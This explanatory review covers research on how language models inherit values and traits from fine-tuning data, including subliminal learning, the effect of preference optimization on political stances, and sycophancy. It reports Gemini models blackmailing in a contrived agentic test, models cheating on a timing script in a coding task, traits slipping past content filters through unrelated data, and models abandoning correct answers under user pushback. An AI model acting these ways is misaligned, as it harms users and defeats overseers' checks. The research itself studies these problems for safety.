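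Skill did not pass from teacher to student in the same way. Feuer and Hegde checked on six benchmarks whether the better teacher also had the better student, and it did half the time, as chance would predict. Six benchmarks are too few to rule out a modest link, but inherited skill does not easily explain the AlpacaEval results. The Qwen and Llama teachers are practically tied on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard, yet their students scored 41.00 and 24.91.

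Feuer and Hegde's explanation is that a student readily copies thoroughness, clear structure and tone, which automatic judges reward, but does not become more accurate by doing so. In five of the 80 comparisons, the Qwen student beat the Llama student but lost to the Llama teacher. In four of those five, the judge had marked the Llama student down for factual accuracy.

Some expressions of value are close to style. A student model may pick up a stock refusal to give opinions as easily as it picks up bold text, but a position on a topic absent from the data may be harder to inherit. Researchers could test this directly with *WILDCHAT-50M* by training students on the same prompts with several teachers' replies, then asking them the 550 questions that Bhatia and colleagues used.

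### Bias, toxicity and preferences

In an older study, *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) used Alpaca's prompts to test what student models inherit when nobody is trying to pass anything on. They call this passive inheritance. In active inheritance, developers select replies to strengthen or weaken a trait. The researchers had Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B each answer Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral on each set of answers. In two of the six pairings, the model learned from its own replies.

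The instructions were ordinary tasks, but the students' scores on tests of bias and toxicity changed. When Llama 2 13B learned from the 7B model's replies, its disability bias score rose from 7.71 to 13.88 percent, while most of its other bias scores fell. Some students became less biased after learning from a teacher more biased than they were.

Both models' replies more than doubled in length after training, so length did not simply follow the teacher either. Before training, Llama 2 7B averaged 196 tokens per reply and Mixtral averaged 148. If each model had copied the other's length, Llama's replies would have become shorter.

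Toxicity rose by at least 8 percent in five of the six students, and by up to 40 percent when Mixtral learned from Llama 2 7B. At least one of those five had learned from its own replies, so another model's toxicity can't be the whole cause. Shimabucoro and colleagues point to an earlier hypothesis that fine-tuning on useful tasks unrelated to safety makes a model forget some of its safety training. If so, a rise in toxicity is an effect of further training in general and is weak evidence about the teacher's values.

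The study's closest measure of values was a test in which the models judged which of two answers was better. Students agreed with their teacher more often after training, by up to 13.2 percent. Llama 2 7B's agreement with human judges rose by 4.6 points to 56.5 percent after it learned from Mixtral, while Mixtral's fell by 9.9 points to 57.4 percent after it learned from Llama 2 7B. Even so, Shimabucoro and colleagues found that the starting model affected these preferences more than the training data did. They suggest that larger datasets and longer training might change that.

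### Date confusion, blackmail and negative emotion in Gemini

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has run the most detailed comparison of prompts and replies. The work began after Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) reported that Gemini models that had gone through only pretraining and SFT behaved much like the finished products on a range of safety tests. The team found that deleting the SFT examples that show an unwanted trait is often a poor way to remove it, despite SFT's apparent influence on such traits. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) investigates the reasons.

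The team studied three traits that Gemini 3 Flash has after its usual SFT but Olmo 3 lacks. To measure date confusion, in which the model doubts that it is really 2026, the team gave it 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026. The blackmail test is a highly contrived scenario in which the model, acting as an agent, can blackmail someone. To measure negative emotion, the team repeatedly told the model it was wrong and had another model rate the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.

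The researchers drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and assembled four sets of replies to them. One set was the original replies, by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three. The researchers then fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set separately.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the student learned from replies written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it learned from the original Olmo replies. Since the base model and the prompts were the same, the difference must come from the replies. The students of Kimi and GLM fitted the same pattern, so it is not specific to the Olmo data. Teachers that scored higher on one of these two tests generally had students that scored higher on it too, though students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers.

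A model can avoid blackmail because it fails to notice the opportunity. Olmo 3 almost never noticed it, so its lack of blackmail is weak evidence about its values. The Gemini student trained on Olmo replies noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the other students, but it was the least likely to blackmail when it did notice. The replies therefore seem to have affected both how often the student noticed the opportunity and how often it then acted on it.

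Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual SFT data with the Olmo prompts, and the choice of teacher then made little difference. Gemini's own prompts may include frustrating situations that the Olmo prompts lack. But replacing the data also changed the replies, and the team did not try other teachers on Gemini's prompts, so they could not tell whether the emotion comes from the prompts or from Gemini's replies to them. Pretraining also plays a part, since Olmo's base model showed significantly less negative emotion than Gemini's after both were trained on the same Olmo data.

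### Swapping replies and dropping prompts

The team next looked for the replies that passed on date confusion and blackmail. They first picked either the Gemini reply or the Olmo reply at random for each prompt. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini replies. Blackmail was noisier and took fewer Gemini replies to appear. Feuer and Hegde had found a similar regularity when they blended teachers, with the students' benchmark scores close to those predicted from the separate parts.

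The team then changed the replies only on chosen groups of prompts. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, the Gemini reply or the Olmo reply mentioned a date. This small group had a large influence on date confusion:

| Replies to the 734 date prompts | Replies to the other 9,266 | Date confusion in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Present |
| Olmo | Gemini | Absent |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini | Present |
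| Gemini | Olmo | Present |
| Olmo | Olmo | Absent |

Replacing Gemini's replies on 7 percent of the prompts removed the trait, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. In the formula above, deletion sets the weight of the date prompts to zero. The student then has no examples of how to handle a date and must generalise from the other 9,266 Gemini replies, which apparently produce the same confusion. Replacement keeps the weight but changes the teacher's probabilities, so the student gets 734 examples of different behaviour.

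The blackmail result was the same with the 540 prompts where either reply involved roleplay. The team interprets this to mean that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with a scenario, and that a student that inherits this tendency blackmails too. If that is right, the student has learned to play along more than it has learned to approve of blackmail. This habit looks harmless when a user requests fiction but harmful in a test of an agent.

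The other groups of prompts affected date confusion no more than their size would predict, but almost all of them affected blackmail. In the most extreme case, the team used Gemini's replies on 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, that one of the two models had refused. Blackmail increased, although these prompts made up less than 1 percent of the data. The blackmail scores were noisy, so this result would be more convincing if repeated runs confirmed it.

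If the same holds for contested topics, deleting examples would be a weak way to change a stance. If a developer removed every political conversation from WildChat, the student might still learn refusal-style neutrality from GPT's replies on other subjects. Having another teacher answer the political prompts might work better. None of these studies tested this with stances, and opinions may not behave like date confusion.

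### Why the traits survive filtering

Google DeepMind considered seven explanations for why filtering fails. One is that pretraining instills the trait so firmly that no SFT data can remove it. But training on the Olmo replies removed date confusion and blackmail, which rules out this explanation for those two traits.

In two of the explanations, the prompts cause the behaviour. A strange selection of prompts, such as one made up entirely of trick questions, might cause strange behaviour even if the replies were perfect. Or the prompts might not cover the situation in the test, so the student falls back on what it learned in pretraining. Neither explains date confusion or blackmail, because both traits appeared and disappeared while the prompts stayed the same. A gap in the prompts could still explain negative emotion.

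Two other explanations start from the persona selection model, which treats training as a search for an assistant character that would plausibly have written all the examples. The first is that the model may have learned about a "Gemini" character from its pretraining text. SFT examples in which the assistant calls itself Gemini would then bring out the whole character, including traits that appear in none of the examples. The team doubts the simple version of this idea, because a single Gemini character should have made all three traits rise and fall together. The second is that the character could come from the SFT data itself, since an assistant that would write the other 9,266 replies may also doubt the date.

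A more mundane possibility is that the filter misses mild examples. A reply might express slight caution about a recent event without openly doubting the year, and the student might generalise from this to outright disbelief. The results fit this explanation about as well as they fit the idea of a character learned during SFT. The team saw the smooth rise in date confusion as mild evidence for a learned character, but did not consider the question settled.

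The last explanation is subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait from data unrelated to that trait. If this were common in ordinary fine-tuning, developers could not ensure that a teacher's replies were safe by checking their content.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues first reported subliminal learning in 2025. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They gave a teacher model a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, saying that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. After a program discarded any answer that was not a properly formatted list, they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the system prompt.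 For comparison, they trained another copy on numbers from a teacher with no special instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy trained on the animal-loving teacher's numbers often named that animal more frequently than the other copy did.

The effect also appeared with politicians. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. Qwen normally refused 20 to 25 percent of questions about its favourite politician, and students whose teachers loved a politician refused less often. The effect varied widely by animal and by model. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on the numbers meant to promote them. Google's Gemma showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and Ministral, from the French company Mistral, showed almost none.

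Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. The teacher's trait amounts to a small change in those weights. Under suitable conditions, training the student to reproduce any of the teacher's outputs, even if they are only numbers, moves the student's weights in a similar direction.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the effect to a single direction in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They define it as the average difference that the trait's system prompt makes:

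$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[h(s_{\text{trait}} \oplus x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}} \oplus x)\big]$$

Here h gives the activations, x is a request for numbers, s is a system prompt, and ⊕ joins two texts in order. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. When they removed the system prompt and added the direction instead, the student acquired the trait. Different models represent the same concept along different directions, which would explain why the trait passes poorly from one model to another.

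### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

Most of these experiments used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W₀, the new matrix is:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Training changes only the narrow matrices B and A. The rank r sets how complex the addition can be, and α controls its size. Full fine-tuning changes all of W₀ instead.

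Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. The best rank depended on the trait, and in Qwen it was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. The effect also depended on the system prompt. At rank 32, a student with a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training. With an empty system prompt, the figure was 12.9 percent, not far above the untrained model's 8.9 percent. They concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to transmit behaviour reliably. Blank and colleagues also found no subliminal learning under full fine-tuning.

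More recent evidence contradicts the general claim. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the effect after full fine-tuning of Pythia-160M, a small base model. Blank and colleagues had failed to produce the effect with plain gradient descent, but it appeared here with that optimiser at a much higher learning rate than usual. Earlier failures may therefore reflect the training settings, although a result from such a small model does not show how strong the effect would be in a large chatbot.

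Tang and colleagues' findings weaken DeepMind's main argument against subliminal learning, which is that Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different initialisations, so the teacher's traits should not have passed to the student this way. Tang and colleagues found transfer between models that differed in initialisation, training data, size and architecture, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students preferred the target animal more strongly than every control did, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When initialisation and data order both differed, 19 percent of students passed this test, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Different initialisations therefore make subliminal learning an unlikely explanation for a large effect, but they don't rule it out.

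DeepMind also argues that students did not simply copy their teachers' scores, since they showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers. This is weak evidence on its own, because subliminal learning can also be partial or uneven. The swapping experiment gives a better reason to doubt subliminal learning. When the team replaced the Gemini replies that mentioned dates, date confusion disappeared, even though 9,266 other Gemini replies remained. If the trait had spread through unrelated data, those remaining replies should have been enough to pass it on. The replacement replies might have overridden a hidden signal, but a simpler explanation is that the student learned how to treat dates mainly from replies that mentioned them.

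Ordinary replies can convey attitudes they don't state. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes using normal-looking text to transfer positive sentiment about Catholicism, the United Kingdom and Ronald Reagan between different model families. Unlike a list of numbers, such text can hint at an attitude through its words or examples, so the transfer may not require a hidden code specific to one model. A filter that searches for explicit political positions could miss these hints.

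## Whether later training changes inherited values

Preference optimization usually follows SFT and can change the stances a model picks up from WildChat or Alpaca. Bhatia and colleagues found that two popular preference datasets moved those stances only a little on most topics, while DPO on pairs of replies written to disagree with each other moved them a lot. Among newer models, Gemini scored about the same on safety tests with and without its later training, but Olmo 3 lost some of the caution it had gained in SFT. How much survives depends on how the preferred replies differ from the rejected ones, and probably also on how strongly the training pushes the model.

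### How PPO, DPO and SimPO treat the SFT model

All three algorithms start from the SFT model. PPO and DPO also keep a frozen copy of it, called the reference model, to measure how much the model has changed during training.

PPO first trains its scoring model, called the reward model r(x, y), on the preference pairs. The SFT model then writes its own replies, the reward model scores them, and training lowers this loss:

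$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term pushes the model towards replies that score well. The second is a penalty that grows as its replies become less like the reference model's, and β sets the size of the penalty. As Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explain, the ideal solution has a simple form:

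$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here Z(x) just makes the probabilities add up to one. The best possible model is therefore the SFT model with its probabilities reweighted. As an invented example, suppose that replies opposing abortion earn 0.5 more reward than any other reply:

| SFT model's share of opposing replies | β | Share in the ideal solution |
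|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 2% | 0.1 | 75% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 1.5% |

A small β lets the reward override what the model learned in SFT, but replies that the SFT model almost never writes still stay rare. Bhalla and colleagues warn that if a behaviour is too rare after SFT, later training can hardly teach it without damaging other abilities. PPO adds another difficulty because it learns only from replies that the model itself writes during training. If nearly all of those are neutral, the reward model seldom has an opposing reply to score.

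DPO dispenses with the reward model. Solving the equation above for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). DPO combines this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for contests between two options, in which the preferred reply y_w beats the rejected reply y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Both replies answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels and leaves the DPO loss:

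$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each fraction compares the model in training with the reference model on one reply. At the first step the two models are identical, both logs are zero, and every pair has a loss of 0.69. If training makes the preferred reply 2.7 times as likely as before and the rejected one 2.7 times less likely, then with β at 0.1 the loss falls only to 0.60, and changing the model further in the same direction would still lower it.

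In theory, a larger β keeps a DPO model closer to the SFT model, as it does in PPO. Bhatia and colleagues describe this effect for PPO but the opposite effect for DPO, so their advice on β is worth checking before use.

SimPO uses no reference model at all. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two replies and asks for a gap of at least γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

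The SFT model is only the starting point here, and the loss has no term that keeps the model close to it. But Li, Wu and colleagues show in *Select Before Use* that the choice of SFT checkpoint substantially affects how well preference optimization works, and that the common practice of taking the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss often fails.

### What popular preference datasets did

Bhatia and colleagues continued training their SFT models on two preference datasets, using 60,908 pairs from each. The pairs in UltraFeedback come from ratings of several models' replies for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Those in HH-RLHF come from comparisons of replies for helpfulness and harmlessness.

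For Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat, the stance profile on abortion stayed nearly flat with both datasets and all three algorithms. The paper also gives figures for three topics after training on UltraFeedback, apparently for the same model:

| Topic | PPO: support | PPO: neutral | DPO: support | DPO: neutral | SimPO: support | SimPO: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
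| Immigration | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.18 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | −0.18 | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.27 | −0.24 |

Bhatia and colleagues summarise such changes as minimal. That is fair for abortion, where SFT had raised the neutral share by 0.73, but hard to accept for climate change, where SFT had raised it by 0.25 and SimPO reversed almost all of that increase.

The neutral share fell in all nine cases. Under PPO and SimPO, almost all of the lost neutrality became support, while under DPO some or most of it became opposition. Training on UltraFeedback's preferences removed some of the neutrality that the model had learned from WildChat, even though the raters were not scoring political stances.

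### The value gap

To explain why the changes were mostly small, Bhatia and colleagues looked at the difference in stance between the two replies in each pair, which they call the value gap. They gave each reply a probability of support, neutral and oppose, as before, then took the Euclidean distance between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\text{gap}(y_w, y_l) = \sqrt{\sum_{s}\big(p(s\mid y_w) - p(s\mid y_l)\big)^2}$$

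If one reply is 100 percent supportive of a topic and the other is 100 percent opposed, the gap is about 1.41. If one reply is 80 percent neutral and 10 percent supportive and the other is 70 percent neutral and 20 percent supportive, the gap is 0.14. In both datasets, most pairs had a very small gap. The replies differed mainly in length, tone and writing style, so training on them taught the model little about which side to take.

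This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because it considers the size of the gap between preferred and rejected replies but not its direction. Small gaps in random directions cancel out, but if the preferred reply is slightly less neutral in thousands of pairs, each pair pushes the model the same way. The fall in neutrality after UltraFeedback looks more like the result of consistent gaps, although Bhatia and colleagues did not report the average direction.

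A gap in some other respect may also change values indirectly. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that preference training can pass on sycophantic agreement even when the data is neutral. A small gap in stance therefore doesn't show that a dataset will leave all of a model's values unchanged.

### Pairs with opposed stances

Bhatia and colleagues then built a dataset with a deliberately large gap. They collected 9,453 prompts on their 11 topics from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer each one twice, choosing that model because it seldom refused. They used system prompts to instruct it to hold a strong belief in favour of the topic for one answer and against it for the other, and to reflect that belief in every reply.

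For example, when asked what people can do to fight climate change, the model listed strategies in one reply and warned in the other that climate policies can eliminate jobs and raise living costs. The supportive reply was always preferred in one version of the dataset and always rejected in the other.

The appendix gives results for each topic. Averaged over the 11 topics, the change towards the preferred stance was:

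| SFT model | Algorithm | Change in support when pairs prefer support | Change in opposition when pairs prefer opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B, WildChat | PPO | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3-3B, WildChat | DPO | +0.42 | +0.49 |
| Llama-3-3B, WildChat | SimPO | +0.17 | +0.01 |
| Qwen-3-4B, WildChat | PPO | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Qwen-3-4B, WildChat | DPO | +0.44 | +0.23 |
| Qwen-3-4B, WildChat | SimPO | +0.15 | 0.00 |
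| Llama-3-3B, Alpaca | PPO | +0.05 | +0.36 |
| Llama-3-3B, Alpaca | DPO | +0.11 | +0.27 |
| Llama-3-3B, Alpaca | SimPO | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The DPO results support the value-gap explanation. DPO barely moved stances with UltraFeedback but shifted them by nearly half the scale when the paired responses disagreed.

Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO strengthens stances the SFT model already holds but shifts it only partway towards stances it lacks. That describes Qwen fairly well, but not the WildChat-trained Llama. On abortion, DPO raised that model's opposition by 0.90 and cut its neutral share by 0.85, so at least 85 percent of its stance probability must have been neutral before DPO and at least 90 percent opposed afterwards. On the death penalty, opposition rose by 0.81, while support rose by only 0.30 in the reverse condition. Even on immigration, the paper's example of a partial shift,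 opposition rose by 0.46 and support by 0.53 in the two conditions.

The reported pattern is clearer under SimPO, which moved both WildChat models towards support but hardly at all towards opposition. When the preferred responses in the pairs expressed opposition, Llama became less supportive on nearly every topic, but it mostly shifted to neutrality instead of opposition.

The figures probably understate what the models learned on some topics. For family values, the system prompts contrasted inclusive families with traditional ones, but the classifier's topic, "family and relationship values", covers both. The classifier may therefore count a model that has learned to defend traditional families as supportive. This would explain why training the WildChat-trained Llama to oppose raised both its measured support on this topic, by 0.18, and its opposition, by 0.20.

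The dataset also contains no pair in which the preferred reply is neutral. The results therefore show that DPO can make a neutral model take sides, but they leave open whether it can make an opinionated model neutral, which a developer starting from Alpaca might want.

### Algorithm or learning rate?

The differences between the algorithms are hard to interpret because DPO's apparent ability to change values could come partly from its higher learning rate. Bhatia and colleagues trained with DPO at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and with PPO and SimPO at 5 × 10⁻⁷, following common practice for each. The learning rate scales the size of each update, and DPO's rate was 20 times as high.

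Drift times give another reason to suspect the learning rate. Bhatia and colleagues explain SimPO's modest effect by its margin: once the preferred reply is ahead by γ, training puts little pressure on the model to keep changing. If so, stances should level off early. But when the pairs preferred support, the WildChat-trained Llama came close to its highest support only 90 percent of the way through the run on abortion, climate change, religion and work, and only at the very end on immigration. (The main text gives a drift time of 0.34 for immigration, but the appendix gives 1.00.) Such late movement suggests that the model was changing slowly, not that it had already reached the margin. Changing γ also made little difference to the results, as one would expect if small updates were the limit.

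The researchers attribute PPO's limited effect on values to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. When they varied β, which sets the size of the penalty, a smaller penalty allowed larger shifts, so the penalty does limit the change. But it can't be the whole explanation, because PPO shifted the values of the Alpaca-trained Llama considerably.

### How firmly a model holds its stances

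When PPO used preference pairs that favored opposition, it raised the Alpaca-trained Llama's opposition on all 11 topics, by between 0.16 on race and 0.54 on economic policy. The WildChat-trained Llama's opposition rose by at most 0.14. Neutrality learned from WildChat may be harder to change than support learned from Alpaca, perhaps because the WildChat model had trained on far more text.

Another possible explanation is that PPO learns from replies the model itself generates. The Alpaca model's replies already expressed opinions before PPO and probably varied in stance on a given question, so the reward model could favour the more critical ones. The WildChat model's replies were mostly neutral, so there was little difference in stance to reward. On this view, the WildChat model stayed more neutral because it rarely generated anything else, rather than because it had a stronger preference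 for neutrality.

WildChat's neutral examples fit this second reading. Bhatia and colleagues classified 500 of them and found that 62 percent were refusals and 38 percent were balanced discussions. A model that has learned to decline a question gives much the same reply each time the question is asked.

The DPO results also count against firm neutrality. DPO supplies both replies, so the model does not have to generate an opposing one itself. Under DPO the order reversed, with the WildChat-trained Llama moving 0.49 towards opposition and the Alpaca-trained one 0.27. How firmly neutrality holds therefore seems to depend on the combination of model and algorithm, not on the dataset alone.

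All of this evidence comes from one base model, Llama. The published changes for Qwen trained on Alpaca are identical to Llama's in every cell, which looks like a copying error, so they can't be used as a second case.

### Gemini with and without its later training

Bhatia and colleagues cite a Google DeepMind comparison of Gemini models as a sign that their finding about stances extends to safety. DeepMind's interpretability team fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's usual SFT data, then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

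In one test, the models faced dilemmas, and another model judged how often they made the wrong decision and how often they seemed aware of being tested. Other tests measured how often the models refused harmless requests that look harmful, and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. In a coding environment, the models had to speed up a program, as measured by a timing script they could not edit, and the team counted how often they cheated. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's site for developers, and checked the replies for unwanted behaviours.

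The team had not expected the SFT-only and production models to score so similarly, and warns against applying the result to other model families or future versions of Gemini.

The comparison does not separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, because the published results include no scores for the models before SFT. One reader of the post asked about this. Another suggested that the result could be explained by Gemini's reinforcement learning for safety not being very effective. In that case, the result would be evidence about Google's methods but would show little about what later training can do.

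A trait that a teacher model gained through reinforcement learning can also pass to later models through SFT data, as Google DeepMind points out in its follow-up on data filtering.

### Olmo 3 stage by stage

Olmo 3's developers released a checkpoint after every training stage, so outsiders can see what each stage did. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tracked the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model from pretraining to the finished version. They tested it with 43,960 queries, each of which sets two values from a list of 265 against each other without naming them. A language model scores how far each reply favours either value, and a Bradley–Terry model uses these scores to rank the values.

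Safety-related values, such as responsiveness to trauma and suitability for a user's age, rose in the ranking during SFT and fell during DPO. Values such as luxury and sexual freedom rose during DPO. Reinforcement learning changed the ranking least. Most of the change during DPO came from the model refusing less often. A reply that refuses a risky request scores well on many protective values at once, so a change in how often the model refuses can shift much of the ranking.

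A ranking shows the order of the values but not how dangerous the model became. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, provide a more direct measure. They sent the same checkpoints harmful requests from two collections, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether the answers gave real help. SORRY-Bench also has its own judge, which applies a different standard:

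| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | SORRY-Bench, unsafe | AILuminate, unsafe | SORRY-Bench's own judge, request fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |

DPO undid only a small part of SFT's improvement when Claude was the judge, and about a quarter of it when SORRY-Bench's own judge was used. Unsafe answers also became more common during DPO in the Think version. Bhalla and colleagues likewise found that DPO on Olmo's preference data made a model easier to jailbreak than it was after SFT.

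The preference pairs suggest how later training could change inherited values. *Olmo 3* reports that for the Think version, the preferred replies came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, a much weaker model. The aim was to teach better reasoning. The Instruct data uses the same method, along with pairs judged by a language model. DPO also teaches any other consistent difference between the strong and the weak model, including in how readily they refuse. The preferred replies also introduce a new teacher model after SFT.

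Reinforcement learning for Olmo's Instruct model rewarded open-ended chat as well as tasks with checkable answers, so it is not quite right to suggest that reinforcement learning had a small effect because Olmo's rewards came only from checkable tasks. The training set included 18,761 prompts from WildChat, and a language model scored the quality of replies to open-ended chat. Such prompts may have had little effect on values because they were a minority of the 171,950 in total.

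### Can the findings be reconciled?

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Google DeepMind compared only the SFT-only model with the finished model, so it would have missed changes that one stage made and a later stage reversed. On SORRY-Bench, Olmo's rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.0 percent after SFT to 5.3 percent after DPO, then fell to 3.9 percent. Someone who saw only the first and last figures might also call them remarkably similar. On AILuminate, however, the rate doubled between SFT and the finished model, so Olmo's later training had a lasting effect there.

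Fewer refusals could explain both the modest fall in neutrality on immigration that Bhatia and colleagues found and the modest rise in Olmo's unsafe answers. If much of the WildChat model's neutrality consists of refusals, preference data that rewards engaging with the question should make it less neutral, and training on UltraFeedback did make it less neutral on all three topics with published figures. Rewarding engagement would also make Olmo answer more harmful requests. Testing this explanation would require sorting neutral replies into refusals and balanced discussions before and after preference optimization, which none of these teams did.

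The value gap between preferred and rejected responses also helps explain what later training changes, if it covers more than political stances. UltraFeedback's paired responses seldom differ on abortion, so training on them hardly changed models' stances on it. Olmo's pairs may differ more consistently in willingness to comply, which would increase compliance. Nobody outside Google can check this for Gemini, because Google has not published its preference data or rewards.

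The results suggest that stances learned in SFT tend to survive later training when nobody has selected the later data for stance. They do not support a general rule that SFT permanently sets a model's values, because DPO in Bhatia and colleagues' own experiment moved a model from almost entirely neutral on abortion to almost entirely opposed. The evidence that stances survive comes from small models trained on a single SFT dataset, and neither the Gemini nor the Olmo study tested political stances separately.

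## How imitating example replies affects sycophancy

The stance profiles in Bhatia and colleagues' experiment can't measure sycophancy. Other researchers test for it by challenging a model's answers. In these tests, models trained on example replies abandon a correct answer much more readily than base models do when a user simply objects. Synthetic data written to reduce sycophancy can do so, at least on narrow tests. It is still unclear which makes a model more sycophantic, ordinary chat logs or ordinary synthetic data, and a search found no experiment that compared the two using the same base model.

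### Deference and capitulation

A user can suggest a wrong answer before the model replies, by writing "I think the answer is B" above the question, or object after it replies, by writing "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) call the model's response to the early claim "deference" and its abandoning of an answer it has already given "capitulation." Earlier studies disagreed about whether sycophancy comes from pretraining or later training, partly because some measured deference and others measured capitulation.

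Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model families, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, they tested the base model and the versions after SFT, after DPO and at release. For Tülu 3, which starts from the Llama 3.1 base model, they tested the same three later versions. For Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, they tested only the base and released models.

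The multiple-choice questions came from four datasets. The researchers showed each question with and without a one-sentence suggestion that named an option, and recorded the probability the model gave to each answer letter as its next token. They varied how forceful the suggestion was and who made it: the user, a professor, a stranger, or a stranger who is nearly always wrong.

### Firmness, push and flips

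A model changes its answer only if the suggestion outweighs its own preference. To separate the two, Yao and colleagues measure how far the model's own answer â is ahead of the suggested option x, first without the suggestion s and then with it:

$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p_0(\hat a) - \log p_0(x), \qquad \text{gap}(s) = \log p(\hat a \mid s) - \log p(x \mid s)$$

$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}(s)$$

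The starting gap measures how strongly the model favors its initial answer, and the push measures how much the suggestion reduces that gap. A flip, in which the model's answer changes to x, requires a push at least as large as the starting gap.

As an invented example, suppose the correct answer is C and the user suggests B:

| Invented model | Suggestion | Probability of C | Probability of B | Gap | Push | Answer |
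|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | | C |
| Base | "I think the answer is B" | 0.36 | 0.48 | −0.29 | 1.39 | B |
| Fine-tuned | None | 0.96 | 0.02 | 3.87 | | C |
| Fine-tuned | "I think the answer is B" | 0.90 | 0.075 | 2.48 | 1.39 | C |

The suggestion cuts the odds of C against B to a quarter of their original value in both models, but only the base model switches from C to B. Counting these switches would suggest that fine-tuning had made the model less sycophantic, when it had only made the model favor C more strongly before the suggestion.

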